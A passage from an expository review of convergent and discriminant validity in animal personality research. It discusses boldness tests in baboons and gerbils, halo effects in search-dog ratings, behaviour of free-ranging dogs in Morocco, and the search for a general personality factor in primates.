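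A principal components analysis, which replaces a set of correlated measures with a few uncorrelated ones, reduced the five times to two components. The first explained 50.3% of the variance and mostly reflected how long a baboon inspected and handled the food. The second explained 37.3% and mostly reflected how quickly it approached and first touched the food. Carter and colleagues describe these as willingness to engage and willingness to approach.

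Observers' ratings correlated at .56 with willingness to engage (95% confidence interval about .35 to .71). They were not significantly related to willingness to approach, for which the published result is equivalent to a correlation of about .17. Many people would consider a quick approach bold, and a study that timed only the approach might have concluded that ratings and experiments disagree.

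Carter and colleagues concluded that boldness ratings and experiments target the same behaviours, and they encouraged researchers to use both. They attributed the remaining disagreement partly to the fact that observers see a baboon in many situations, while the experiment covers only one. They also advised against sorting animals into types. When they divided the baboons into bold, intermediate and shy, agreement between the methods depended on the cut-offs and was best for the most extreme animals.

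They found it encouraging that Uher and Asendorpf had also reported a correlation of .56 in apes, but the ape figure is an average over 17 traits, while the baboon figure is for one. Two earlier zoo studies that they list had more mixed results. Of the correlations between rated items and test responses, 12 of 48 were significant in a study of 53 black rhinoceroses, and 22 of 75 were significant in a study of 44 cheetahs. Those studies compared every item with every response, so there was no reason to expect all the pairs to agree.

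The .56 may also be somewhat too high. Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2014) report in *Personality predicts the propensity for social learning in a wild primate* that the baboons' novel-food score had a repeatability of only .26 over three years. By Tryon's rule, a score that unreliable should not correlate above about .51 with anything. Chance could explain the excess. The foods also changed from year to year, and the baboons may have changed too. If they did, the score was more reliable within 2009 than across years, and the ratings would describe partly a lasting trait and partly what a baboon was like that season.

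Carter and colleagues say that their design covers a single trait. Only the first of Campbell and Fiske's criteria therefore applies, and there is no cross-trait baseline. The missing baseline matters because the rating item is broad. A baboon that "retreats readily from others" may be low-ranking rather than shy, and "positive" and "assured" are approving words. Halo alone can't explain the agreement between ratings and experiments, since the experimental scores are times taken from film. But if observers had also rated dominance and sociability, those ratings might have predicted how long a baboon handled an egg as well as the boldness ratings did.

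### The puff adder

Researchers also measure boldness by how animals respond to danger. In *How not to measure boldness* (2012), Carter, Marshall and colleagues tested whether this measure agrees with one based on responses to novel food. Over three years they presented 57 baboons from the same troops with unfamiliar foods and a stuffed puff adder, a venomous snake. The later social-learning paper reports 153 snake presentations. In each, the researchers recorded whether the baboon approached, vocalised, bared its teeth, flagged its tail, stopped, backed away, or directed behaviour at itself.

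Carter and colleagues found no correlation between how baboons responded to a strange food, an egg, and how they responded to a snake. If both tests measured boldness, the baboons that lingered over the egg should have been the calmest around the snake. Within the snake test, the baboons that showed the most alarm also inspected the snake for longer. Long inspection counted as bold in the egg test, but scoring the snake test the same way would have rated the most alarmed baboons as the boldest.

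Unreliable scores probably don't explain the lack of correlation between the two tests. The snake response had a repeatability of .34, so single trials of the two tests could not be expected to correlate above about .30 even if they measured the same trait. But scores averaged over nearly three trials of each test could correlate at up to about .54, and with 57 animals a correlation of .26 is significant. The study would therefore very likely have detected a single shared trait. It could have missed a weaker link, since two traits that truly correlated at .40 would have produced an observed correlation of only about .21, too small to be significant.

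Carter and colleagues kept the name "boldness" for the response to food and renamed the response to the snake "anxiety". Correlations alone can't show which test should be called boldness. An influential definition by Réale and colleagues restricts boldness to reactions to risk and excludes reactions to novelty. Under that definition, the snake is the proper test of boldness and the coloured eggs measure something else.

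The social-learning study gives some independent support for treating boldness and anxiety as separate traits. Baboons watched an experienced animal deal with a novel food, and the researchers then tested whether the watchers handled that food for longer than before. Bolder baboons improved more, and so did more anxious ones. If boldness and anxiety were opposite ends of one dimension, they should have had opposite effects. The result for boldness is partly circular, because the first trial with the food also contributed to the boldness score. In a second task, with maize hidden in a milk carton, boldness predicted which baboons got the food, but anxiety was not in the final model.

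A similar gap appears in birds. *When aggressiveness could be too risky* measured superb fairy-wrens' boldness, exploration and aggressiveness in captivity, then simulated a predator in the wild. It reports that only aggressiveness, measured with a mirror, predicted how the birds responded.

### One name for two traits, two names for one

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy when one name is used for two different traits, such as "boldness" toward an egg and "boldness" toward a puff adder. The jangle fallacy is the reverse, when two names are used for the same trait. If one researcher calls a rat's reaction to an open arena "emotionality" and another calls it "fear", readers may think they have learned about two traits.

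In *Animal personality*, a review of methods in behavioural ecology, Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012) argue that both mistakes threaten the field. Researchers measure the single trait of boldness with novel objects, novel environments and predators, and these tests often give conflicting results. Burns (2008) gave guppies three supposed tests of boldness. Entering an open arena correlated with emerging from shelter, but neither correlated with the response to a novel object. In pumpkinseed sunfish, Coleman and Wilson (1998) found that reactions to a threatening object did not correlate with reactions to a novel food, much as in the baboons. Dingemanse and colleagues (2007) had a different problem. Their sticklebacks behaved the same whether the next compartment held a predator or was empty, so the researchers renamed what they had taken for a response to risk.

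Researchers also use one test for many traits. They have used the open-field test, in which an animal enters an unfamiliar arena, to measure activity, exploration, boldness, fear, emotionality and, with several animals at once, gregariousness. An animal that can move freely between its home cage and the arena probably shows curiosity, while one that a researcher places in the arena with no way out is more likely to show fear or anxiety. The two components of the baboons' response to food suggest that a single test can also reflect two traits.

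Carter and colleagues point out that two tests intended to measure one trait may fail to correlate because they measure different traits. Researchers usually conclude instead that the trait depends on context, so that an animal is bold about food but not about predators. A positive correlation is also ambiguous, because the tests may measure either one trait or two distinct traits that tend to occur together (a behavioural syndrome).

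A third test can help show whether an animal's reaction to a novel object reflects exploration. If it does, the reaction should correlate with how the animal explores an open field and not with its aggression toward other animals. If it correlates with aggression and not with open-field exploration, Carter and colleagues would interpret it as boldness. That interpretation depends on boldness and aggression being correlated, which also needs testing.

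They recommend a procedure with three stages:

1. Before collecting data, choose a method and check that the test makes sense for the species. A very strong stimulus may make all the animals react alike, and a time limit can hide differences. In the baboon experiment, every animal that never approached the food got the same latency.
2. For each trait, choose a main test, another that should agree with it and another that should not. State in advance which tests should correlate.
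3. Check that each test gives repeatable scores and is relevant to the animal's natural life, then check convergent and discriminant validity. If the correlations don't match the predictions, reconsider the assumptions.

This would be a great improvement on using one test per trait, but Carter and colleagues set a stricter standard for discriminant validity than Campbell and Fiske. They ask for no correlation between tests of different traits, not just a lower one. This rule rejects traits that are distinct but related. It is also too easy to pass when there are few animals or the tests are unreliable, because hardly any correlation will be significant. And since behavioural ecologists mostly rely on recording behaviour, their tests often share method variance.

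### Failure to converge and collapse into one factor

If two tests of boldness disagree, or if all the tests in a battery agree, that is evidence against a list of distinct traits. These are opposite results, and the table shows how to distinguish them.

| Result | Same trait name, different tests | Different trait names, different tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct traits | High correlations | Lower correlations |
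| Failure to converge | Low correlations | Low correlations |
| Collapse into a general factor | High correlations | Nearly as high |

In the simple model, the general share $g$ and the trait share $t$ are both small when tests fail to converge, while $g$ is large and $t$ is small when tests collapse into a general factor. A jingle fallacy appears as a low correlation in the first column, and a jangle fallacy as a high correlation in the second column. A general factor is like a jangle fallacy across every trait in the battery.

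The baboons' scores for their responses to food and to the snake did not correlate, so the two can't share much of a general component. This is evidence against a single dimension of timidity behind both responses.

Renaming the snake response "anxiety" turns the missing correlation from evidence that two tests of boldness disagree into evidence that boldness is distinct from anxiety. The second conclusion would require another measure of anxiety that agrees with the snake test. For example, observers could have rated the baboons' anxiety as they rated their boldness.

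### Five traits in two species of gerbil

Measuring more traits lets researchers test directly for a shared dimension. In *Multi-assay approach shows species-associated personality patterns in two socially distinct gerbil species*, Tchabovsky, Surkova and Savinetskaya (2024) tested 12 midday gerbils, which live mostly alone, and nine Mongolian gerbils, which live in family groups. They gave each gerbil the same series of tests twice, three days apart.

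The researchers measured docility as the time a gerbil stayed still in a cloth bag. For boldness, they timed how long it took to come out of a dark box after a metal cylinder dropped noisily nearby. Exploration was the time it took to sniff the cylinder, anxiety the time to climb down from a raised platform, and sociability the time to approach an unfamiliar male in a wire cage. The platform and stranger tests also began with the gerbil in the dark box, so the researchers could time how long it took to come out in three situations.

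In the table, a higher score always means a slower or less active gerbil. The averages are simple means of the published correlations.

| | Midday gerbils | Mongolian gerbils |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence from the box in different situations: average | .69 | .63 |
| Range | .53 to .82 | .34 to .91 |
| Different traits: average | .28 | .24 |
| Range | .02 to .51 | −.29 to .62 |
| Significant correlations between different traits | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

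Tchabovsky and colleagues concluded that the traits are mostly independent and that no common background trait, such as temperament, governs them. They found no pair of traits that was significantly linked in both species, and cautiously suggested that such links differ from species to species.

The data are evidence against a dominant general factor, but weaker evidence against a modest one. All ten correlations between traits were positive in midday gerbils, as were eight of ten in Mongolian gerbils. A correlation of .28 would need about 50 animals to reach significance in an ordinary test. The lack of shared pairs is weak evidence, since picking two of the ten pairs at random in each species would produce no overlap 62% of the time. Some trait scores were also unreliable. In midday gerbils, a component combining exploration and anxiety had a repeatability of almost zero.

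Other features of the study could make the traits look more alike than they are. A gerbil that never left the box got the maximum of 300 seconds for both boldness and exploration, so its two scores had to match. In a principal components analysis of both species combined, all nine measures loaded in the same direction on the first component, which explained 44.9% of the variance. This could reflect a shared test rather than a general factor, because five of the nine measures were times to emerge from the same box. Five measures that correlated at .65 with each other, and at zero with the other four, would produce a component explaining 40% of the variance on their own. The observed component explained an average of only about 17% of the variance in the other four measures.

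Repeating the emergence test also makes the comparison between .69 and .28 less informative. The .69 shows that a gerbil leaves the same box at a similar speed in different situations, which is closer to reliability than to agreement between methods. The other four traits had only one test each, so the study can't show whether any of them converges across tests.

The stranger test may measure different traits in the two species. Mongolian gerbils attack strangers, so Tchabovsky and colleagues suggest that a quick approach in this species shows social boldness rather than sociability. If so, using the label "sociability" for both species would be a jingle fallacy. The researchers also suggest that boldness and anxiety may be a single risk-taking trait in midday gerbils, which would make treating them as separate traits a jangle fallacy, though the correlation between them was only .30.

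If the gerbils' scores do share a weak general dimension, it is probably speed or activity. Every score is a number of seconds spent waiting or keeping still, and the total time a gerbil took to complete the tests was repeatable in both species (.60 and .87). Halo can't explain the overlap, just as it couldn't for the rats' running.

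## Dogs: expert ratings, test batteries and natural behaviour

Unlike the gerbils' scores, which were all times in seconds and did not depend on opinion, the only measurements of working dogs are often marks given by trainers and handlers who watch them work. Halo is therefore again a possible reason for separate traits to look alike.

In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, Rooney and Clark (2021) set out to design a form that a British military handler could fill in alone after each search. They wanted it to rate several behaviours separately because training or working conditions may affect some and not others. The form would be useful only if handlers could tell the behaviours apart, so they tested discriminant validity for each rater as well as for the whole group.

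### Twelve ratings of each search

The form covers vehicle search dogs, which look for explosives in and on vehicles, and high assurance search dogs, which look for buried bombs along routes and in buildings. Rooney and Clark chose 11 behaviours from 54 interviews with people who work with these dogs, and added speed after talking to military staff.

Fifteen raters then watched 16 films of vehicle searches, and 16 raters watched 16 films of high assurance searches. Nearly all the raters were military trainers, instructors or handlers. After each film, which lasted about six minutes, they scored all 12 behaviours from 1 to 5 and the dog's overall ability from 1 to 10. Rooney and Clark asked them to judge each behaviour in isolation and to resist being swayed by any overall good or bad impression of the dog, but gave them no training.

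The table shows how well two raters agreed about each behaviour and how strongly that behaviour correlated with overall ability across all the ratings.

| Behaviour | Vehicle: agreement between raters | Vehicle: correlation with overall ability | High assurance: agreement between raters | High assurance: correlation with overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search pattern | .22 | .51 | .49 | .83 |
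| Control | .17 | .57 | .47 | .81 |
| Consistency | .19 | .64 | .39 | .71 |
| Thoroughness | .23 | .66 | .33 | .64 |
| Motivation | .47 | .69 | .27 | .57 |
| Detecting and locating | .15 | .47 | .27 | .55 |
| Distraction | .33 | −.56 | .27 | −.42 |
| Confidence | .41 | .59 | .07 | .40 |
| Strength of indication | .21 | .42 | .27 | .38 |
| Stamina | .30 | .56 | .09 | .38 |
| Independence | .12 | .44 | .05 | .23 |
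| Speed | .33 | .42 | .16 | .19 |

The average of a whole group's ratings was much more reliable than one person's. Its reliability exceeded .7 for 11 of the 12 behaviours in vehicle searches and for nine in high assurance searches. But a handler working alone has no group ratings to average, and no single rater's reliability came near .7.

### The .85 threshold

Rooney and Clark allowed for unreliability in the scores. They counted a rater as failing to separate behaviours $a$ and $b$ if

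$$r_{ab} > .85\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between that rater's two sets of scores and $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are the reliabilities of the two behaviours. This is the same as asking whether the corrected correlation exceeds .85, a common but, as they say, arbitrary cut-off. For control and search pattern in high assurance searches, the reliabilities are .934 and .938, so the limit is .80. For confidence and independence, which have reliabilities of .530 and .427, it is only .40. Rooney and Clark flagged any pair of behaviours that at least three raters failed to separate.

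They also counted uncorrected correlations above .7 between behaviours, which they called "convergent validity", and wanted as few of these as possible in a short form. This use of the term is nearly the reverse of the usual one, since the scores are for different behaviours and come from one method.

One weakness is that the threshold uses the reliabilities of the group's average ratings but is applied to the correlation between one rater's scores, which are far less reliable. With the single-rater reliabilities for control and search pattern (.47 and .49), the limit drops from .80 to .41. The average rater's correlation between the two was .76, so by this stricter standard the typical rater did not distinguish between them.

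Correcting .76 by the single-rater figures gives 1.59, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but here they evidently aren't. A rater who scores a dog's control too high in one film probably scores its search pattern too high as well.

### Which behaviours raters failed to separate

In vehicle searches, no two behaviours correlated above .7 across all the ratings. The highest correlations were between motivation and speed (.64) and between motivation and stamina (.63). Individual raters had more trouble telling behaviours apart. For nine of the 15 raters, search pattern and consistency correlated above .6, but this correlation ranged from −.40 to .90 across raters, so the overlap was not visible in the combined ratings. Some raters also failed to separate thoroughness, control and distraction from these two behaviours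 or from each other.

High assurance raters separated the behaviours less well. Control and search pattern correlated at .77 across all the ratings, and consistency correlated at about .66 with each. At least half the raters failed to separate behaviours within the group of control, search pattern, consistency and independence. The average high assurance rater had correlations stronger than .7 for 7.6 of the 66 possible pairs of behaviours, compared with 3.5 for the average vehicle rater. These counts are rough because, with only 16 films, a correlation of .7 has a 95% confidence interval from about .31 to .89.

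Overall ability correlated most strongly with search pattern and control in high assurance searches, and with motivation, thoroughness and consistency in vehicle searches. Speed and strength of indication (how clearly a dog signals a find) correlated fairly weakly with overall ability in both.

### Halo, dependent skills or both

Rooney and Clark consider two explanations for the overlap in high assurance searches. The raters' general impressions may have influenced their scores, or the behaviours may really occur together, which they call "true halo". They suggest that true halo could have arisen if the films showed too narrow a range of performance, but ratings made at the live searches suggested a wide range.

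Control and search pattern are probably related partly because of how they are defined. Control is the proportion of commands that a dog obeys and how fast it responds, and a dog with a good search pattern doesn't need constant correction, so a dog that ignores its handler will often do badly on both. But the definitions can't fully explain the correlation, since the same two behaviours correlated at only .50 in vehicle searches.

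If each rater counts as a method, the simple model from the rat data can separate part of the rater's contribution. For control and search pattern in high assurance searches, two raters' scores for the same behaviour ($g + t$) correlate at about .48, and one rater's scores for the two different behaviours ($g + m$) correlate at .76. The individual rater's share of the overlap, $m$, must therefore be at least .28, even if control and search pattern always go together in the dogs. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the measure of agreement also counts it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another. The general share $g$ could be anything from zero to .48, and could reflect real dependence between the skills or an impression that all the raters shared, so the size of any real dependence is unknown.

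The same comparison across all 66 pairs, with distraction reversed, gives a similar result. One rater's scores for two different behaviours correlated at .28 on average in vehicle searches and .30 in high assurance searches. Two raters' scores for the same behaviour agreed at .26 in both types of search. The ratings therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion on average, although some behaviours, such as motivation in vehicle searches, do much better than others.

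The raters' contribution is more complicated than a simple halo, however. Among high assurance raters, the correlation between independence and overall ability ranged from −.91 to .84. They all watched the same 16 films, so the difference must lie in the raters. Some seem to have treated independence as a strength and others as a fault. They may also have meant different things by it, because they did not agree on which dogs were independent, and one pair's independence scores correlated at −.77.

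It is also doubtful that the general impression is an evaluative factor. If overall ability reflected what people value in a search dog, it should correlate most strongly with the behaviours they consider most important. The people interviewed about vehicle search dogs ranked strength of indication second in importance, but its correlation with overall ability is among the lowest. Across the 11 behaviours with importance rankings, the rank correlation between importance and the strength of the link with overall ability is about .09 for vehicle searches and .48 for high assurance searches. However, importance is not quite the same as desirability, and nearly all the behaviours are desirable, so the list is poorly suited to distinguishing evaluation from skill.

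Someone could test how much of $g$ comes from the dogs themselves by coding the films, counting the commands that each dog obeyed and the time it spent off its line. If the coded scores for control and search pattern correlated strongly, the skills would go together in the dogs; otherwise, the raters' scores would reflect a shared impression. Coded control should also agree better with rated control than with rated search pattern. An easier check, which needs no new data, is to correlate one rater's scores for control with another rater's scores for search pattern. In the simple model this correlation gives $g$ directly, but Rooney and Clark did not publish it.

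### Trainers compared with a standardized search

An earlier project did use a second method. *Validation of a method for assessing the ability of trainee specialist search dogs* (Rooney, Gaines and colleagues, 2007) compared trainers' judgements with a standardized search task. *Measuring and investigating factors which affect performance of working dogs* (Rooney, 2015) summarises the results. Scientists' ratings of the dogs' performance in the task reduced to two traits, general search ability and the ability to work without false indications. Objective measures of performance gave four: thoroughness in a free search, ability to locate the target, systematic searching, and the number of false indications.

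The trainers' ranking of the dogs was significantly related to general search ability and to the first three objective measures, but not to false indications, whether scientists rated them or counted them. This is some evidence that search skill has more than one dimension and that a trainer's ranking captures only part of it. However, the ranking gives each dog only one score, so the comparison cannot show whether a trainer's rating of one skill agrees best with the measure of that skill.

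Rooney concludes that trainers rate ability reliably but are "less able to break the traits down". Rooney and Clark describe the 2007 study more favourably, saying it showed that trainers' ratings of individual behaviours were independent of one another and agreed well with objective measures. Neither account gives the trait-by-trait correlations that would show which description is fairer.

Rooney and Clark's team also tried to improve the ratings. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* (Clark and Rooney, 2021), raters scored one behaviour at a time in clips of about 30 seconds. For each behaviour, they scored five clips using plain numbers, then five different clips using a scale with a short description of each point. With the descriptions, agreement was higher for motivation and independence, unchanged for control, and lower for distraction. For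 confidence, agreement rose among vehicle raters and fell among high assurance raters. Practice or the choice of clips could also explain these changes, because the scale with descriptions always came second and was used on different clips.

Clark and Rooney suggest that raters may fall back on a general impression when they find a behaviour hard to grasp. The high assurance ratings give little support for this as a general rule. Raters said independence was the hardest behaviour to score, but on average it had one of the weakest links with overall ability. Scoring one behaviour per clip would not show whether clearer descriptions reduce the halo effect, because it provides no correlations between behaviours.

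Another problem is that handlers would use the form to rate their own dogs, and Clark and Rooney note that handlers tend to be lenient with them. If a handler is generous about every behaviour, a general evaluative factor unrelated to how the dogs search could appear in the ratings.

### Tests for choosing working dogs

Programmes also use behavioural tests to choose which dogs to train. Brady, Cracknell and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests*, found 16 papers on tests relevant to working dogs. Only four reported whether different raters agreed, three whether a single rater was consistent within a session, and four whether dogs got similar results when tested again. Some retest results were poor. In one study of odour detection dogs, retest reliabilities were .28 or less for measures of willingness to work and .13 or less for measures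 of play with objects.

Brady and colleagues examined predictive validity, or whether a test result forecasts success in training or at work. The results often conflicted. One study found stronger startle responses in dogs that later became police dogs, and two others found that less fearful dogs were less likely to pass police or military training. In working dog trials, however, bolder dogs did better. Even consistent results would not show that the tests measure distinct traits. If every test in a battery measured only how good a dog was in general, each would still predict which dogs passed.

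Brady and colleagues did not consider evidence of convergent validity or report on discriminant validity. They found that papers used different names for similar traits, which can lead to the jangle fallacy. To compare the tests, they sorted them into six groups, three linked to positive emotion and three to negative emotion. "Willingness to work", for example, covers searching without interruption, speed over obstacles, trainability and chasing spots of light. A correlation would be needed to show whether dogs that chase lights also search well.

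Their own scheme shows how hard it is to name traits consistently. In their table of traits, they classify tendencies to approach or withdraw as negative emotion, but in their discussion they classify them as positive emotion. They also discuss one study's boldness score under play in one passage and under fear in another.

They argue that confidence and fearfulness are separate traits rather than opposite ends of one. Rooney and Clark's form, however, defines confidence as the absence of fear or anxiety. Researchers would need at least two measures of each trait to settle the matter.

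### Pet dogs and their owners

Owners know their dogs much better than a rater who has seen a six-minute film, and psychologists have found that people judge dogs' personalities about as accurately as they judge other people's. Their comparison used three criteria: whether ratings on items about the same trait agree, whether judges agree with each other, and whether judgements match an outside standard. Meeting these criteria is good evidence that dogs differ in ways people can see, but not that people see several distinct traits. Judges who noticed only whether a dog was nice or nasty could meet all three, as long as they agreed about which dogs were nice and the outside standard also reflected niceness.

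Svartberg (2004), in *A comparison of behaviour in test and in everyday life*, compared dogs' behaviour in a standardized test with their owners' reports of their typical behaviour one to two years later. Earlier work with the test had suggested six specific traits, including playfulness, sociability and aggressiveness, and a broad dimension of boldness. Svartberg reports evidence that three boldness-related traits were consistent. Boldness may be a general factor in dogs, but it describes how readily a dog engages with things. It doesn't obviously rank dogs from bad to good, since an owner may prefer a quiet dog to a bold one.

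### Free-ranging dogs in Morocco

Comparing two kinds of behaviour avoids relying on the owner's opinion. In *Personality traits in free-ranging dogs*, Blenkuš, Range and colleagues (2025) studied dogs around fishing villages in the Souss-Massa region of Morocco, which roam freely but depend mostly on people for food. The researchers tested 201 adult dogs in the street and compared the results with records from the previous six months, when observers walking through the area had noted each dog's location and activity.

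| Trait | Behaviour in the test | Natural behaviour | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability toward people | Approaching, sniffing and touching an unfamiliar woman, and wagging at her | How often it was near people | 197 |
| Sociability toward dogs | Interest in a toy dog over two minutes, and first reaction to it | How often it was near other dogs | 155 |
| Exploration | Looking, wagging and vocalising at a foil balloon on a remote-controlled car | Average distance from the centre of its range | 126 |
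| Aggressiveness | Biting, growling, baring teeth or lunging | Growling, barking or lunging | 201 |

The result was clearest for sociability toward people. A dog that scored one standard deviation higher in the test had about 60% higher odds of being near people at any given sighting. Blenkuš and colleagues also report strong agreement for exploration, but that is an overstatement. The published result ($p$ = .032) is equivalent to a correlation of about .19, so the two measures share less than 4% of their variance.

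For sociability toward dogs, overall interest in the toy did not predict how often a dog was near other dogs. The dog's first reaction did, but not in the direction Blenkuš and colleagues expected. Dogs that approached the toy fearfully were the most likely to be near other dogs, even more than those that approached in a friendly way. One possible reason is that dogs in large packs spend much of their time with familiar dogs and are uneasy about meeting a stranger alone. The observers could not tell familiar dogs from strangers. There was also little variation to predict. The model's estimates imply that dogs were near other dogs in about 94% or 95% of sightings, whatever their first reaction.

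Blenkuš and colleagues did not analyse aggressiveness because it was too rare. Twenty dogs were aggressive in the test and 33 during the observations. Six of the 20 dogs that were aggressive in the test (30%) were also aggressive during the observations, compared with 15% of the other dogs. With so few aggressive dogs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Each of their models links a trait only to the same trait measured the other way, so there is no cross-trait baseline. This matters most for exploration, where the correlation is only .19 and even a small cross-trait correlation could match it. Dogs that were comfortable around people might have taken more interest in the balloon, which people had brought, and might also have ranged more widely through the villages. Tail wagging counted toward all three test scores, so a dog that wags readily would have scored higher on sociability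 with people, sociability with dogs and exploration. Members of the same research group have found that behaviour toward objects and sociability toward people are linked in free-ranging puppies. Blenkuš and colleagues have made the adult data public, so it could be used to test whether interest in the woman predicts how far a dog roams as well as interest in the balloon does.

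## The search for a general factor of personality in apes and monkeys

Blenkuš and colleagues tested the Moroccan dogs for only four traits, and one was too rare to analyse. Questionnaires can cover dozens of traits, so researchers who use them on apes and monkeys have enough measures to look for a general factor directly. The idea of such a factor comes from research on people.

### One factor above the Big Five

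Psychologists often describe human personality with five broad dimensions, the Big Five: extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (trust and cooperation), conscientiousness (discipline and self-control), openness (curiosity and creativity), and neuroticism (anxiety and emotional instability). Many psychologists treat the five as independent, but people's scores on them correlate. A study reprinted in Adams (2012), in *The Evolution of Psychological Diversity in Anthropoids*, reports an average absolute correlation of .29 across 14 data sets that the psychologist John Digman had assembled.

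Digman (1997), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five*, explained these correlations with two broader factors. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and beta combines extraversion and openness. Musek (2007), in *A general factor of personality*, put a single factor above both and called it the Big One. Rushton and Irwing (2008) then fitted such a factor to Digman's correlations. People who score high on it are sociable, agreeable, conscientious, open and calm, which is the desirable end of all five dimensions. Rushton argued that the factor is real and that natural selection favoured it.

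Other psychologists attribute the general factor to halo in ratings of other people and to social desirability bias in self-ratings. A real factor and these biases would produce the same positive correlations when one rater supplies all the scores. As with the search dogs, telling them apart requires correlating one rater's score for one trait with another rater's score for a different trait.

### Several raters for each person

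Biesanz and West (2004), in *Towards understanding assessments of the Big Five*, compared people's self-ratings from different occasions, and also compared self-ratings with ratings by peers and parents. The five traits correlated with one another across occasions, when the same person supplied all the ratings, but were close to independent across different kinds of rater. The evaluative explanation predicts this difference, because repeating a self-rating keeps the rater's bias in both scores.

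DeYoung (2006), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five in a multi-informant sample*, reached a different result with 490 people and four informants for each. The Big Five still correlated in the part of the ratings that informants shared, in the pattern of alpha and beta. Bias in individual raters may therefore explain much, but not all, of the overlap.

*The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) combined these ideas in the halo-alpha-beta model. The model includes a halo factor that affects all five ratings by one rater, and two factors, alpha and beta, that each affect only some of the traits. The table shows which of these factors can produce a correlation, with neuroticism reversed so that high scores are always desirable.

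| Pair of traits | Both ratings by one person | Ratings by two people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Halo and alpha | Alpha |
| Extraversion and openness | Halo and beta | Beta |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | Halo | Nothing |

The bottom row matters most for the Big One, because a real general factor would make agreeableness and extraversion correlate even when the ratings come from different people. When Anusic and colleagues applied the model to ratings by several people, the halo was mostly specific to each rater. That is good evidence against a large general factor in people, although raters who know each other could share an impression.

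### "The Big None"

If the general factor is an old product of evolution, other primates might have it too. In *The Big None*, Weiss, Adams and Johnson (2011) looked for it in chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus macaques and found no evidence of it.

Researchers had already described all three species using closely related questionnaires. *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997) found six factors in people's ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. Five were similar to the Big Five, and the sixth, dominance, describes how well a chimpanzee competes. Researchers found five dimensions in orangutans using an extended questionnaire with 48 items, and six in 111 free-ranging macaques using one with 52 adjectives.

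Weiss, Adams and Johnson asked whether a single higher factor could explain the correlations among dimensions like these. They used three checks:

- **Does a one-factor model fit?** In a confirmatory model, each dimension has a loading on the general factor, and the correlation between any two dimensions should equal the product of their loadings. Six dimensions have 15 correlations, which the model must reproduce from six loadings. The fit was poor in chimpanzees and orangutans but not in macaques.
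- **Do the loadings look like the human factor?** When the researchers extracted a single factor without specifying its loadings in advance, it did not resemble the human general factor in any of the three species.
- **Do two higher factors correlate?** If a general factor stood above two broad factors like alpha and beta, those two should correlate. In all three species, the two factors that the researchers extracted correlated only weakly.

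The acceptable fit in macaques is only weak evidence for a general factor. A one-factor model can fit well simply because the dimensions hardly correlate. A good fit therefore supports a general factor only if the loadings are also large and in the right directions, and in macaques they did not match the human pattern.

The size of the correlations is harder to interpret. Their absolute values averaged .135 in King and Figueredo's chimpanzees and .18 in orangutans, compared with .29 in people. If one factor affected every dimension equally, these averages would equal its share of each dimension's variance. Chance also contributes to them, since unrelated scores in 100 animals would have an average absolute correlation of about .08.

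But the animals' scores are usually averages over several raters, whereas people in personality studies often rate themselves. Averaging reduces the effect of each rater's halo, so the lower correlations in apes could come from the method rather than the species. Unreliable scores also lower correlations. The six macaque dimensions had an average reliability of .48 in the first round of ratings, even after averaging over raters. With the standard correction for unreliability, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to about .31 between error-free scores, though this assumes that the raters' errors on different dimensions are unrelated. The pattern of the loadings is therefore better evidence against a general factor than the low average correlation.

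### The pattern in macaques

The pattern is easier to see in the macaque study in Adams's thesis, which used the same ratings to score each monkey on the dimensions found in macaques and those found in chimpanzees. In the table, the rows are chimpanzee dimensions and the columns are macaque dimensions. Values in brackets are for pairs that overlap heavily in content.

| | Openness | Friendliness | Activity | Anxiety |
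|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | (.84) | .30 | .54 | .08 |
| Agreeableness | .28 | (.80) | .15 | −.01 |
| Conscientiousness | −.37 | −.07 | −.38 | (−.59) |
| Neuroticism | .04 | .00 | .17 | (.73) |

Macaques rated as more conscientious were rated as less open (95% confidence interval for the correlation, −.52 to −.20) and no more agreeable. The negative correlations are more convincing because all the scores come from the same raters. If those raters had simply seen some monkeys as good and others as bad, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness would all have correlated positively. There is also no sign of alpha, because agreeableness was unrelated to anxiety and hardly related to conscientiousness. The correlation between openness and activity is a little like beta.

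Raters also judged each macaque's well-being, based on its moods, its enjoyment of social contact and how content it seemed overall. This was about the closest the questionnaire came to a good-or-bad judgement. Well-being correlated with friendliness (.60), confidence (.59) and low anxiety (.46), but only weakly with dominance (.20) and openness (.11). Raters who viewed a monkey's life favourably apparently did not rate the monkey favourably on every trait.

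The broadest dimension in chimpanzees, dominance, doesn't follow desirability either. A review by Weiss and Adams, also reprinted in the thesis, describes it as a mixture of two traits that are desirable in people, low neuroticism and high extraversion, and two that aren't, low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. It's unclear whether people consider dominance itself desirable in a chimpanzee.

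According to Adams, a study of male Hanuman langurs found three dimensions in ratings of the monkeys and three in their recorded behaviour. Langurs rated as agreeable showed less dominant behaviour, while those rated as confident showed more. If both ratings had mainly reflected one favourable impression, they should have related to dominant behaviour in the same direction.

### Why there is always one factor at the top

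Some researchers have since reported that chimpanzee ratings form a hierarchy much like the human one. In a common method, the researcher extracts one component from all the items, then two, then three, and traces how the broader components divide into narrower ones. The result is a tree with a single dimension at the top.

That single dimension appears because the researcher began by extracting one. Any set of measures has a first component, even if they have nothing in common. As with the gerbils' times to leave the box, a few closely related measures can produce a large first component on their own. Someone who saw only the top of the tree could mistake that dimension for a general factor.

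If 128 animals had scores on 19 unrelated items, the largest component would explain about 10% of the variance by chance, roughly twice the average component's share. Parallel analysis accounts for this by comparing the real components with components from random data of the same size. It shows how many components are larger than chance would produce, but not whether any of them is a general factor.

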